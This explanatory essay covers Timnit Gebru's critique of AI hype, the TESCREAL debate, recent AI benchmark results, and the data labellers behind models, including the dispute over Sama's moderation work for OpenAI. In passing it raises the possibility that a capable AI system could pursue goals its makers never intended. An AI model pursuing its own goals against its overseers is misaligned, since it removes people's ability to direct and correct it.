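# Timnit Gebru on AI Hype and Extinction Warnings: The "Tech Won't Save Us" Interview and the Replies to It

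## What did Gebru argue in the interview?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and criticises the companies that build it. On 19 January 2023, the podcast Tech Won’t Save Us released *Don’t Fall for the AI Hype*, in which its host, Paris Marx, interviewed her. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT seven weeks earlier, and enthusiasts were already calling it a step towards godlike machines. Gebru told Marx that such talk was hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and bring money, attention or deference to the people who make them. She thought it was harmful, mainly because it hid the labour behind the systems and let their makers avoid responsibility.

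Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or emerging AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The term has no agreed definition. Some researchers and executives think AGI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Safety advocates think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe and that preventing it should be a priority now. Many belong to the AI safety community, which works to prevent severe accidents, misuse and loss of control. Gebru comes from the AI ethics community, which focuses on harm that AI systems or their production already cause, such as biased decisions, exploited labour, surveillance and pollution. Some people work in both communities.

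### Her career before the interview

Gebru took her doctorate at Stanford in computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images. She told Marx that several things around 2015 and 2016 drew her attention to the field's harms. She counted five Black people among about 5,500 at an international conference. She also heard Joy Buolamwini, then a researcher at MIT, describe face-detection software that detected Buolamwini's face only when she put on a white mask. In 2018 the two published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men, with a gap of roughly 35 percentage points in one case.

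Gebru has objected to OpenAI since its founders announced in 2015 that they would protect humanity from the dangers of AI. She wrote an angry open letter at the time but never sent it. She resented that a small, mostly white group from Silicon Valley, all trained in the same technique and backed by Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, had appointed itself to protect humanity.

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 and led its ethical AI team with the researcher Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, or a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Gebru recalled that managers at Google began asking why their company did not have the biggest model, while engineers asked her team what could go wrong. She and the linguist Emily Bender, with several co-authors, responded with the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Bender coined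 the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by their probabilities without understanding them.

The paper described several risks of large language models. Training them uses a great deal of energy, and the people who suffer the environmental damage are seldom the ones who benefit. Text from the internet contains prejudice, and collecting more of it does not make the viewpoints more diverse. Readers mistake fluent output for a person's words. Money spent on ever larger models is unavailable for other kinds of research. Gebru told Marx that she did not think any of this was controversial.

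Her job at Google ended over that paper in December 2020. Gebru says the paper had already passed the internal process when managers told her to retract it, then said the Google authors could remove their names instead. She says she asked what process had led to the demand, and Google fired her while she was on holiday. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper without waiting for the internal review and that it ignored too much relevant research. Gebru had written that she would discuss a leaving date if Google did not meet her conditions, and Google said it was accepting her resignation. The two sides agree on much of the sequence but differ on whether the review was complete and whether a conditional offer to leave counts as resigning. About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 people outside the company signed a letter supporting her.

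A year later, in December 2021, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research outside the large companies. She told TIME in *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI’s Problems* (2022) that the people whom technology harms should get to imagine the future they want.

### The argument, step by step

Gebru made her case to Marx in no particular order, between stories about her career. Put in sequence, it has six steps.

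1. "AI" works as a brand. The field covers separate lines of work, such as translation, image analysis and robotics, and machine learning is a technique that many of them share. Ten years earlier, Gebru said, she would not have called herself an AI researcher. The single label, together with hopeful names like "neural network" and "computer vision", makes a narrow tool sound like a relative of AGI. She blamed researchers for this as well as companies.

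2. The people who want AGI present it as a god if they build it well and a devil if they build it badly. Gebru said she did not know what AGI was: "it seems like a God to me". Because this group is the loudest and has the most money, its language colours discussion of every other kind of AI.

3. Crediting the machine with agency moves responsibility away from its builders. If a system seems to have a will of its own, people watch the system and forget the company that made it, the company that deployed it and the regulator. She feared that OpenAI could let the public believe in a near-AGI, print a warning against risky uses, and leave the liability with any court or clinic that had believed the talk.

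4. The spectacle hides what goes into the product. Behind an impressive answer stand data workers, the people paid to label, write, rate or filter training material, some of them for pennies a task. There are also the writers and artists whose work companies took without payment, and data centres that consume energy and water. No restaurant, Gebru said, may serve a dish and tell the customer that it does not know what is in it. If a dataset is too big to document, its owners should not use it.

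5. Money and power collect in a few companies.

6. Critics spend their time cleaning up. They have small budgets and a steady supply of new products to examine, so they never get round to building the alternatives they would prefer.

The first three steps of Gebru's argument concern language and how it affects blame. The last three don't depend on them, since a company can underpay its labellers whether or not anyone calls its product a god. Gebru connects the two halves by claiming that such language keeps the public from looking at what companies do. In the interview, she supported this causal claim with examples but no measurements.

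Her fullest example is about the concentration of power. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a fellow at DAIR, had founded Lesan, a start-up that makes machine translation for a few Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. Then Meta published "No Language Left Behind", a translation project covering about 200 languages, and advertised its accuracy. In Gebru's retelling, a potential investor in Lesan read about it and told Hadgu "your startup is gonna die", believing that Meta had solved the problem and there was nothing left to fund.

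If Meta really had solved translation for these languages, Gebru argued, the earnings would go to one company in one place, and the people who speak them would get none of the money. But Hadgu had looked at the dataset and found "complete gibberish" for some of the languages. In that case Meta's claim was false and could still drive investors away from people able to do the work properly. Either way, Gebru concluded, "centralization of power is where we're headed".

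The example is clever because its conclusion holds whether or not the technology works. But it is weak evidence, since one start-up's trouble with one investor cannot show where a whole industry is going. Gebru was also retelling the experience of a colleague whose company competes with Meta's system, and she did not say whether the investor walked away. Nor did she make clear which languages Hadgu had checked. She mentioned languages with more than 100 million speakers, which may have been a combined figure.

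Gebru illustrated the sixth step with a comparison. Legislators she met were still discussing rules for face recognition and social media, while the companies had moved on to image generators and the metaverse. She said this was like debating the safety of horse carriages when the manufacturers already sell cars. In her analogy, the car makers have also paid off the legislators, ruined public transport and had roads and cities laid out to suit them. Regulators are therefore late in dealing with the product, and even later in dealing with everything that has developed around it.

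Gebru's image of cars and carriages is compatible with her view that the industry oversells itself, because a product can spread quickly, and its makers can lobby effectively, even if it doesn't do everything the advertising promises. She said she had worried about language models in 2020 but had not expected them to become so common within two years. She compared ChatGPT's reception with that of Theranos, the blood-testing company that journalists celebrated before its claims proved false, and predicted that start-ups and venture capital would keep the cycle of enthusiasm going.

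### What she wanted instead

Gebru complained that nobody had asked the AGI companies to "build us a God", yet everyone else had to deal with the results. She wanted critics to divide their effort between exposing harms and funding different technology. DAIR does this by bringing in people who do not usually shape research. Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver, estimated how much the company withholds from each worker in wages. Gebru said she would never have thought to ask that question. Meron Estefanos, a refugee advocate, defended Bitcoin to colleagues who distrusted it, because she had seen refugees use it. Gebru, who was also sceptical of Bitcoin, said she had to listen to someone who had rescued 16,000 people from trafficking.

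DAIR was also starting a series of essays called Possible Futures, meant to show that the direction of technology is not fixed. One would be about what an internet for our grandmothers might have looked like. Gebru's own grandmother could not read or write, spoke no English and lived with paralysis for years, so no company would have thought of her as a customer. The plan was to imagine a network that served her, then work out what parts it would need. In January 2023 this was more a question than a design, and Gebru admitted she had to force herself to make time for it. She later talked to Tech Policy Press about technology that serves and honours elders.

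### What the episode does not contain

Gebru spoke only briefly about existential risk in the interview. She remarked that the same people call AGI the single existential risk to humanity and keep building it ("so I'm lost"), and she recalled OpenAI's founding promise to save humanity. She did not address any argument for the risk, such as the worry that a capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. She also did not describe any technical limit on what language models might become able to do. Her firmest prediction was that the industry's vision of utopia, in which chatbots and robots replace human company, "won't happen" and would be grim if it did.

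The word TESCREAL does not appear in the interview either. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use this acronym for seven movements that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. She named two of them: effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. She recognized their language in OpenAI's promises of an unimaginably great future, and said that events had vindicated her long-standing attention to a group others considered niche.

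Marx raised the contrast between the far future and the present, saying that longtermists worry about humanity's distant prospects and are disconnected from the problems people face today. Gebru replied "Exactly" and then talked about how the industry had rebranded "big data" as AI. She agreed with Marx but did not go as far as the distraction argument, which is that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Her own complaint in January was narrower and more personal, that the builders of AGI were using up the time of people like her. The explicit distraction argument became firmer later in 2023, the year safety advocates published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

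### How she has restated it since

Gebru first returned to the programme on 18 January 2024, and the charge was now in the episode's title, *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* (Marx, 2024). She and Marx talked about how AI companies had shaped regulation, and about the industry's part in Israel's military campaign in Gaza. The original interview had touched on the military side only in passing. She came back on 13 March 2025 for *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era w/ Timnit Gebru* (Tech Won't Save Us, 2025), which covered AI as an object of rivalry between states and promises the companies had not kept. The episode's references now included her paper with Torres on TESCREAL.

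In 2026 Gebru was still making her older case about research and resources. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview for Scientific American, Satyanarayana (2026) asked her to describe the state of American science, and she called her own field "corporate-driven and sloppy". She said researchers test systems on the data they trained them on and skip proper documentation. She wanted funding that does not come from corporations or the military. She also gave a better example of an alternative than the one she had offered Marx, because it already existed. Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company, builds tools for reviving languages and runs them on its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. It closely resembles Lesan, and is evidence that a small organisation can do such work, though not that it can withstand competition from a much larger company.

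In August, Gebru said in *Deep Unlearning* (2026), from the American news programme Democracy Now!, that the internet, from which AI systems learn, "represents hegemonic views", and that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper made much the same point six years earlier.

On 30 September the Stockholm foundation behind the Right Livelihood Award, a prize for work towards a more just and peaceful world, named Gebru as one of four recipients. The citation honours her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). Concentrated power was the fifth step of her 2023 argument.

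Gebru mentioned existential risk only in passing in 2023, but by 2026 it was a main target of her criticism. Goodman (2026) interviewed her for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* on 1 October, two days after President Donald Trump and leading technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Gebru said that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that they can avoid liability under existing laws. She called the claims of existential risk overblown and the lobbying regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. In 2023 she had said that talk of godlike machines made it easy to evade responsibility, but she now accused executives of using it for that purpose.

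Her longest recent statement of the view came a month later. In Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she described telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist", whereas in 2023 she had said only that she did not know what AGI was. She now spoke of utopia and apocalypse instead of a god and a devil, and she spelled out the message as she saw it, that the future will be wonderful if we, the good people, control the machine and catastrophic if anyone else does. She also recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every single human and that AI could. She told the story as a criticism of Musk, but he was drawing an ordinary distinction between a disaster and an extinction, and she did not say why she thought he was wrong that AI could kill everyone.

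Gebru suspected that executives had intensified their warnings about extinction with share offerings and defence contracts in mind, and added that they were now using the warnings as an excuse not to go public. Both claims could be true of different companies at different times, but it is hard to test a motive that would explain both selling shares and not selling them.

Gebru has not yet published the argument as a book. Her *Deep Unlearning*, part autobiography and part manifesto, is due in the United States on 16 February 2027 and in Britain on 2 March.

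## Is talk of superhuman AI marketing and ideology?

Gebru argues that the industry's talk of superhuman AI sells products and expresses a belief system decades older than ChatGPT. She gave Marx the first explanation at length in January 2023, but touched on the second only in her remarks about effective altruists and longtermists. She and Torres later developed the second in a paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in April 2024.

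The marketing and ideology explanations are in slight tension, because someone selling a product doesn't have to believe the pitch. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres wrote that Microsoft and Google want profits from the systems that OpenAI and Google's laboratory DeepMind are building, but that profit is "only part of the picture" and the beliefs are the rest. On this account, the founders can sincerely believe the pitch even if the investors care only about profit.

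### The sales pitch

Gebru dates the rebranding of her field as "AI" to about 2012. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the marketing back much further, to the grant proposal in which John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. They had a mixed set of problems, needed to please a funder, and wanted to distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. The name now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, write text and supposedly recognise criminals from photographs. Bender objects that the shared name suggests one technology can do all of this, so a success in one area makes the others look more credible than they are.

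The promise of AGI takes this further, because it is a promise of one system for everything. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the idea that AGI is imminent tilts many debates about what AI is doing to society and makes the industry's present course look inevitable. Objecting to a data centre's water use, for instance, looks petty to anyone who believes the AI it runs will soon cure cancer.

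A company might advertise that its product could kill everyone, Gebru argues, because the warning also advertises how powerful the product is and comes with an offer to keep that power in safe hands. She used Musk as her example at a 2023 public event with Torres, which Truthdig published as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* She thought Musk, whom others had called inconsistent, was perfectly consistent, because he predicts an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company. He did it after Google bought DeepMind, and again after Microsoft invested in OpenAI, when he signed the open letter calling for a pause and then announced his own AI company. The pattern is suggestive, but it would look the same if Musk sincerely feared the technology and trusted only himself with it.

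### Seven movements in one acronym

Torres, who was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement, told the Truthdig audience that the acronym began as a way to save space. Nearly every person in the draft had several affiliations, and listing them all made the paper unreadable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expected the singularity and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

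The names in the table come from Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper.

| Movement | Central idea | People Gebru and Torres connect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves until they become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, through technology and free markets | Max More |
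| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass people and cause a rupture in history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism (the modern form) | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better; the community grew up around the website LessWrong | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
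| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom, Hilary Greaves |

Longtermism matters most to the argument about AI, because it weighs present problems against the number of people who could live in the future. Torres cited an estimate that 10^58 people, most of them digital, could live in the part of the universe we can reach. By that estimate, an action that lowered the risk of extinction by only one part in 10^40 would save an expected 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will put reducing extinction risk ahead of almost any present problem, including the poverty of about 1.3 billion people, by a measure that counts more than income.

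Gebru first heard this argument before she knew the word for it. More than ten years before the Truthdig event, an acquaintance came back from an effective altruism conference and told her that Peter Thiel, the keynote speaker, had called AI the thing to work on if you want to save the world. The acquaintance explained that even a tiny chance of a murderous superintelligence outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, but she could ignore it because the people who believed it were on the fringe of her field and many colleagues laughed at them. By 2023 they were funding and founding the companies that dominated the field, which is the background to her telling Marx that she felt vindicated.

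### The descent from eugenics

Eugenics was the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres divide it into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of their paper. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and worked over generations by encouraging some people to reproduce and preventing others from doing so. The second followed advances in genetic engineering, which made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres put the TESCREAL movements in this second wave.

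They link the waves through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They then trace a line from transhumanism to AGI through Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI", co-wrote the first book on the subject and wanted to create what he called transhuman AGI. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had expected a subtle connection with eugenics and was surprised, and rather sad, to find a direct one.

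Gebru and Torres also offer evidence that old attitudes survive. Leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence in 1996. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are outbreeding the rest, among the existential risks. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, said the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a metric for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ of 100.

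Jaiswal reports the paper's estimate that current and former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Musk and Thiel had funded DeepMind, and that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruist donors, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud.

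This is decent evidence about where the pursuit of AGI came from. DeepMind and OpenAI made AGI their aim when most of the field thought the idea eccentric and there was no product to sell, so profit alone doesn't explain their beginnings well. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a scholarly history of the wish to escape politics through technology, also finds that this kind of thinking is now very influential in Big Tech and the US government. But beliefs that explain why a company began don't necessarily explain why Microsoft and Google spend what they do today, and the eugenic ancestry explains even less. The messages and the IQ scores are a good reason to worry about who gets to plan humanity's future, but they have no bearing on what a language model can do.

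### Why a system for everything is hard to test

The paper also contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Gebru once designed circuits, and she told The Markup that this experience led to her earlier paper "Datasheets for Datasets". An electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists the conditions it works under, and Gebru wanted the makers of AI to supply something similar.

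In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, she and Torres start from the same practice. Engineers state what a product is for and the conditions under which people will use it, then test whether it works within those limits. They can test a program that translates medicine labels from English into Amharic this way. A system that is supposed to do anything has no stated limits, so it "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", according to the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced. Its makers also can't say which uses to forbid, and because its datasets are so large, they are unlikely to document or even understand them. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build well-scoped systems instead.

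One can object that general-purpose products such as ordinary computers already exist, and that a tester can check a chatbot for one use or one danger without listing everything it might do. Such tests are useful, but even together they don't provide the general assurance that a phrase like "safe AGI" implies.

Some of the people Gebru criticises would agree with her that nobody should be building AGI now. Yudkowsky expects far more from the technology than she does, but he holds that nobody knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, and he wants AI research to stop indefinitely. The 2025 position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* makes a milder recommendation on scientific grounds. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, and recommends that researchers name specific engineering and social goals and pursue several approaches at once.

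### Objections to the acronym

James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, before the paper came out, with "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They called the thesis a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, but he and Sennesh argue from the left, which makes it harder to treat the bundle as the creed of billionaires. On Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), they were still discussing what was wrong with the acronym and what might replace "bourgeois futurism".

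The label "conspiracy theory" seems unfair, though, because Gebru and Torres rely on published manifestos and open affiliations and don't allege a secret plan. They also answer the charge of incompatibility. Torres divides the bundle into "doomers", who think AGI will probably kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who think it probably won't and want it soon. Both camps hope for immortality, digital minds and the settlement of space, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's verdict that their visions of the future are "more or less identical".

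Ozy Brennan, who writes about effective altruism and rationalism as an insider, concedes a good part of this. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Their quarrel makes sense only because both assume that AI is among the most important technologies and that the future will soon get very strange. In the same way, Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant, who would notice that both believe in elections. Brennan thinks Torres goes wrong by assuming that everybody in a debate believes its premises. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements.

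In their paper, Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views and claim only that the views drive the race. That is reasonable, but if people can work on AGI or fear it without holding these views, the views can't be used to explain away their opinions. *Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 study of the assumptions behind AGI talk, cites Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is".

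Gebru herself raised the hardest cases for her theory. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much to create deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, and both now warn of extinction. As she told the Truthdig audience, neither came from the bundle. She attributed Hinton's change of mind to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Bengio's followed a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and she wondered whether scientists like him want to feel important. These explanations are guesses about two people's minds, and they make the theory nearly impossible to test, because anyone who believes in the risk can be counted as either an insider or a convert. The enormous improvement in the systems over a few years could also have changed the two scientists' minds.

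The remaining complaint is that critics of TESCREAL rely on guilt by association. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics and traces their rhetoric to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. The post may be right about that, but this origin wouldn't refute the critics any more than Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society refutes transhumanism.

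Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts. Whatever their ethics, people who think AI could wipe out humanity within 30 years will put that risk first, and people who don't will prioritize the climate. This is true of anyone who puts the risk at several per cent, since ordinary concern for people now alive is then enough reason to prioritize AI, but not of someone who puts it at one in a trillion and justifies the priority by the 10^58 possible future lives. Brennan says hardly anyone reasons that way, although the acquaintance who explained the matter to Gebru evidently did. Brennan writes mainly about Torres's essays and doesn't address the engineering argument.

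### What a motive can and cannot show

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about all of this, and executives profit from a hope they inherited from eugenicists, what the executives say about superhuman AI might still be true. A motive for making a claim is not evidence against it. If an executive would announce superhuman AI whether or not it was coming, the announcement gives us no information, so we should disregard it rather than believe the opposite. Regulators ask for drug trials for the same reason, since a company will praise its drug whether or not it works.

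Steven Johnson made a related point when Gebru criticised his New York Times article about large language models. He answered that "taking LLMs seriously is not just ‘AI hype.’" The same rule applies to Gebru, who runs an institute that presents itself as an alternative to the big companies. Her position gives her a reason to criticise them, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

Motives matter when outsiders can't check a claim, as when a company describes a model it hasn't released. But outsiders can now check much of what is said about superhuman AI. The word "hype" combines three claims that are better judged separately: that AI systems can do very hard intellectual work, that they do it reliably, and that they will make everyone richer.

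### Testing the hype charge

Scepticism about the first claim was reasonable in January 2023. Marx reminded Gebru that around 2015 people had expected self-driving cars to put all drivers out of work, and the metaverse had just flopped. Gebru herself said a Theranos-type collapse might happen "at some point", but that comparison fits only a product that turns out not to work. As late as March 2025, the notes to her second return to Tech Won't Save Us said the companies' big promises "fail to materialize".

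That expectation has not held. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI added a very difficult Tier 4 to FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

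In the same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the achievement was sustained accuracy more than discovery. Gebru's complaint to Satyanarayana that researchers test their systems on the data they trained them on doesn't apply here, because a proof checker verifies every step regardless of the model's training data.

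The most telling evidence on whether talk of superhuman AI is marketing may come from critics of the AI companies. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, declared that the companies' race to solve famous problems is harming their subject. They had a strong motive to belittle the results, but they accepted that AI can now solve major problems and objected that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

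These results don't make the systems godlike. Mathematics suits them unusually well because a computer can check the answers, and skill at proofs doesn't show whether a system would pursue goals of its own. Gebru told Duran in November that machine gods don't exist, and no system now in use is one. But her statement is a weak basis for predicting the next few years, given how much the systems improved in the past year.

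The second claim, about reliability, has held up less well. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy, starting with ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The questions were chosen to be hard for models, so everyday error rates may well be lower. Still, a model that answers a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next is a poor choice for a clinic. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Their results give Gebru's engineering argument some experimental support.

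Gebru's complaint to Goodman that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as "all-knowing" is therefore partly right. It is fair to call the systems unreliable, and they are plainly not all-knowing. But "faulty" leaves out most of what is interesting about machines that can write out a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A system can be both very powerful and unreliable, and people who fear accidents would call that the worst combination.

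The evidence so far favours the sceptics on the third claim, the economic promise. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. This is a small gain from one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, partly because most of the money goes on imports. It also measures the effect of companies' spending on AI, whereas the promise was that everyone would gain from using it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". They could grow once businesses learn to use the systems, but the national accounts do not yet clearly show the "unimaginably great" future that Gebru mocked in 2023.

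## What is known about the workers behind AI?

Gebru told Marx that the spectacle of AI hides the people who make it. The evidence about these workers is better than that about executives' motives, because it includes payslips, contracts and court rulings. But most of it comes from a few workplaces, a large share of them in Kenya.

### Where people come in

Companies start building a language model by collecting text from the internet, and most of the people who wrote it had no idea they were contributing. Companies also pay workers for new material. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* lists transcription, image descriptions, and text or recordings made to order.

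Someone then has to label the data, because a program learns to recognise cats from pictures that a person has marked as cats. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 essay by Williams, Miceli and Gebru in the magazine Noema, traces the present system to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images that researchers released in 2009. The researchers used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that splits a big job into tiny tasks among many workers and pays them for each one, sometimes only a few cents.

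Training a chatbot takes more than labeling data. A model that has only learned to predict web text will continue whatever text it is given, so people write good answers to sample questions and the company trains the model to imitate them. Other people rank several of the model's answers to the same question. The company uses these rankings to train a second program to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that this program rates highly.

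People have to read violent or sexual material before software can filter it out. They label passages by type, and engineers train a detector on the labels. The detector screens a chatbot's answers and can remove similar passages from future training data. Social media moderators do closely related work, since their decisions about posts also train automatic filters. Workers also check a product's output after its release, and some impersonate the AI when it fails.

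The company that owns the model seldom employs these workers. It may post tasks on a platform like Mechanical Turk, or hire an outsourcing firm that recruits staff where wages are low. Outsourced workers have a contract with the firm and none with the company. The company decides what work it wants and what it will pay the firm, but it can say that the firm is responsible for wages and counselling.

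### The Noema essay

Gebru cited the essay in her interview. She wrote it with Adrienne Williams, the former Amazon driver, and Milagros Miceli, who has worked closely with data labellers in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina. They argue that companies look for workers with few options, such as refugees and prisoners, and then manage them like machines. Sama, an outsourcing firm, gave its Kenyan moderators 50 seconds to judge each Facebook video, however long it was. Williams and many other drivers buckled their seat belts behind their backs, because Amazon's software checked that the belts were buckled but the schedule left no time to put them on.

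At the time, most research in AI ethics was about removing bias from data and making models fairer and more transparent. Williams and colleagues wanted the field to focus on labour instead, because they saw cheap labour as a cause of the other harms. They reasoned that releasing harmful systems so quickly would no longer be profitable if companies could not exploit workers, and that workers with a union could refuse unethical practices without fearing for their jobs. They therefore asked researchers to plan their studies with workers and to support labour organising across borders.

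It also asks well-paid engineers, who are harder to replace, to stand up for everyone else. Two Amazon designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, helped organise a climate walkout in 2019 and say the company threatened to fire them. Amazon fired them later, hours after a colleague invited office staff to hear warehouse workers talk about conditions during the pandemic. The US labour board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled.

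The essay stretches its subject by counting delivery drivers and warehouse staff among the workers who power AI, since their complaint is mostly about software that manages them. It also treats hidden labour as a reason to doubt that the machines are autonomous. That is fair for the start-ups that paid people to pose as their chatbots. But the people who labelled the training data are not involved when the finished system answers a question, so we can learn little from their work about what the system can do.

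### What TIME found at Sama

In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) traced one of these chains from end to end. The article came out the day before Gebru's interview. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees, who stayed anonymous to protect their livelihoods.

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people did the work. The workers and Sama disagree about much of what it involved.

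| | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |
| OpenAI's rate of $12.50 an hour | Six to nine times what workers took home | Covers infrastructure, salaries, benefits and supervisors |

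The dispute over workload matters because a worker has about two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift, but nearly eight at 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. All four employees said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of bestiality committed in front of a child, and called the work torture.

OpenAI confirmed that the labels had helped build a detector for ChatGPT. It said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health. It also said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse tasks without penalty.

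Sama had other costs to cover, so the gap between $12.50 and $2 was not all profit, but it does show how little of the money reached the people who read the material. The contracts were also small for OpenAI, which was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion and could have doubled its whole payment to Sama at almost no cost to itself. This makes it hard to accept that the company couldn't afford to pay more, but it also weakens the hope, expressed in the Noema essay, that fair pay would slow the companies down.

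Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a pilot project to collect violent and sexual images. A billing document listed some of the 1,400 sample images as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories of images after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had not wanted such images or opened the files.

### Workers who study their own workplaces

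Four interviews in one firm are a small sample. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR runs with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, has a wider scope because workers do the research. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain the method in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. They adapted it from a questionnaire that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880.

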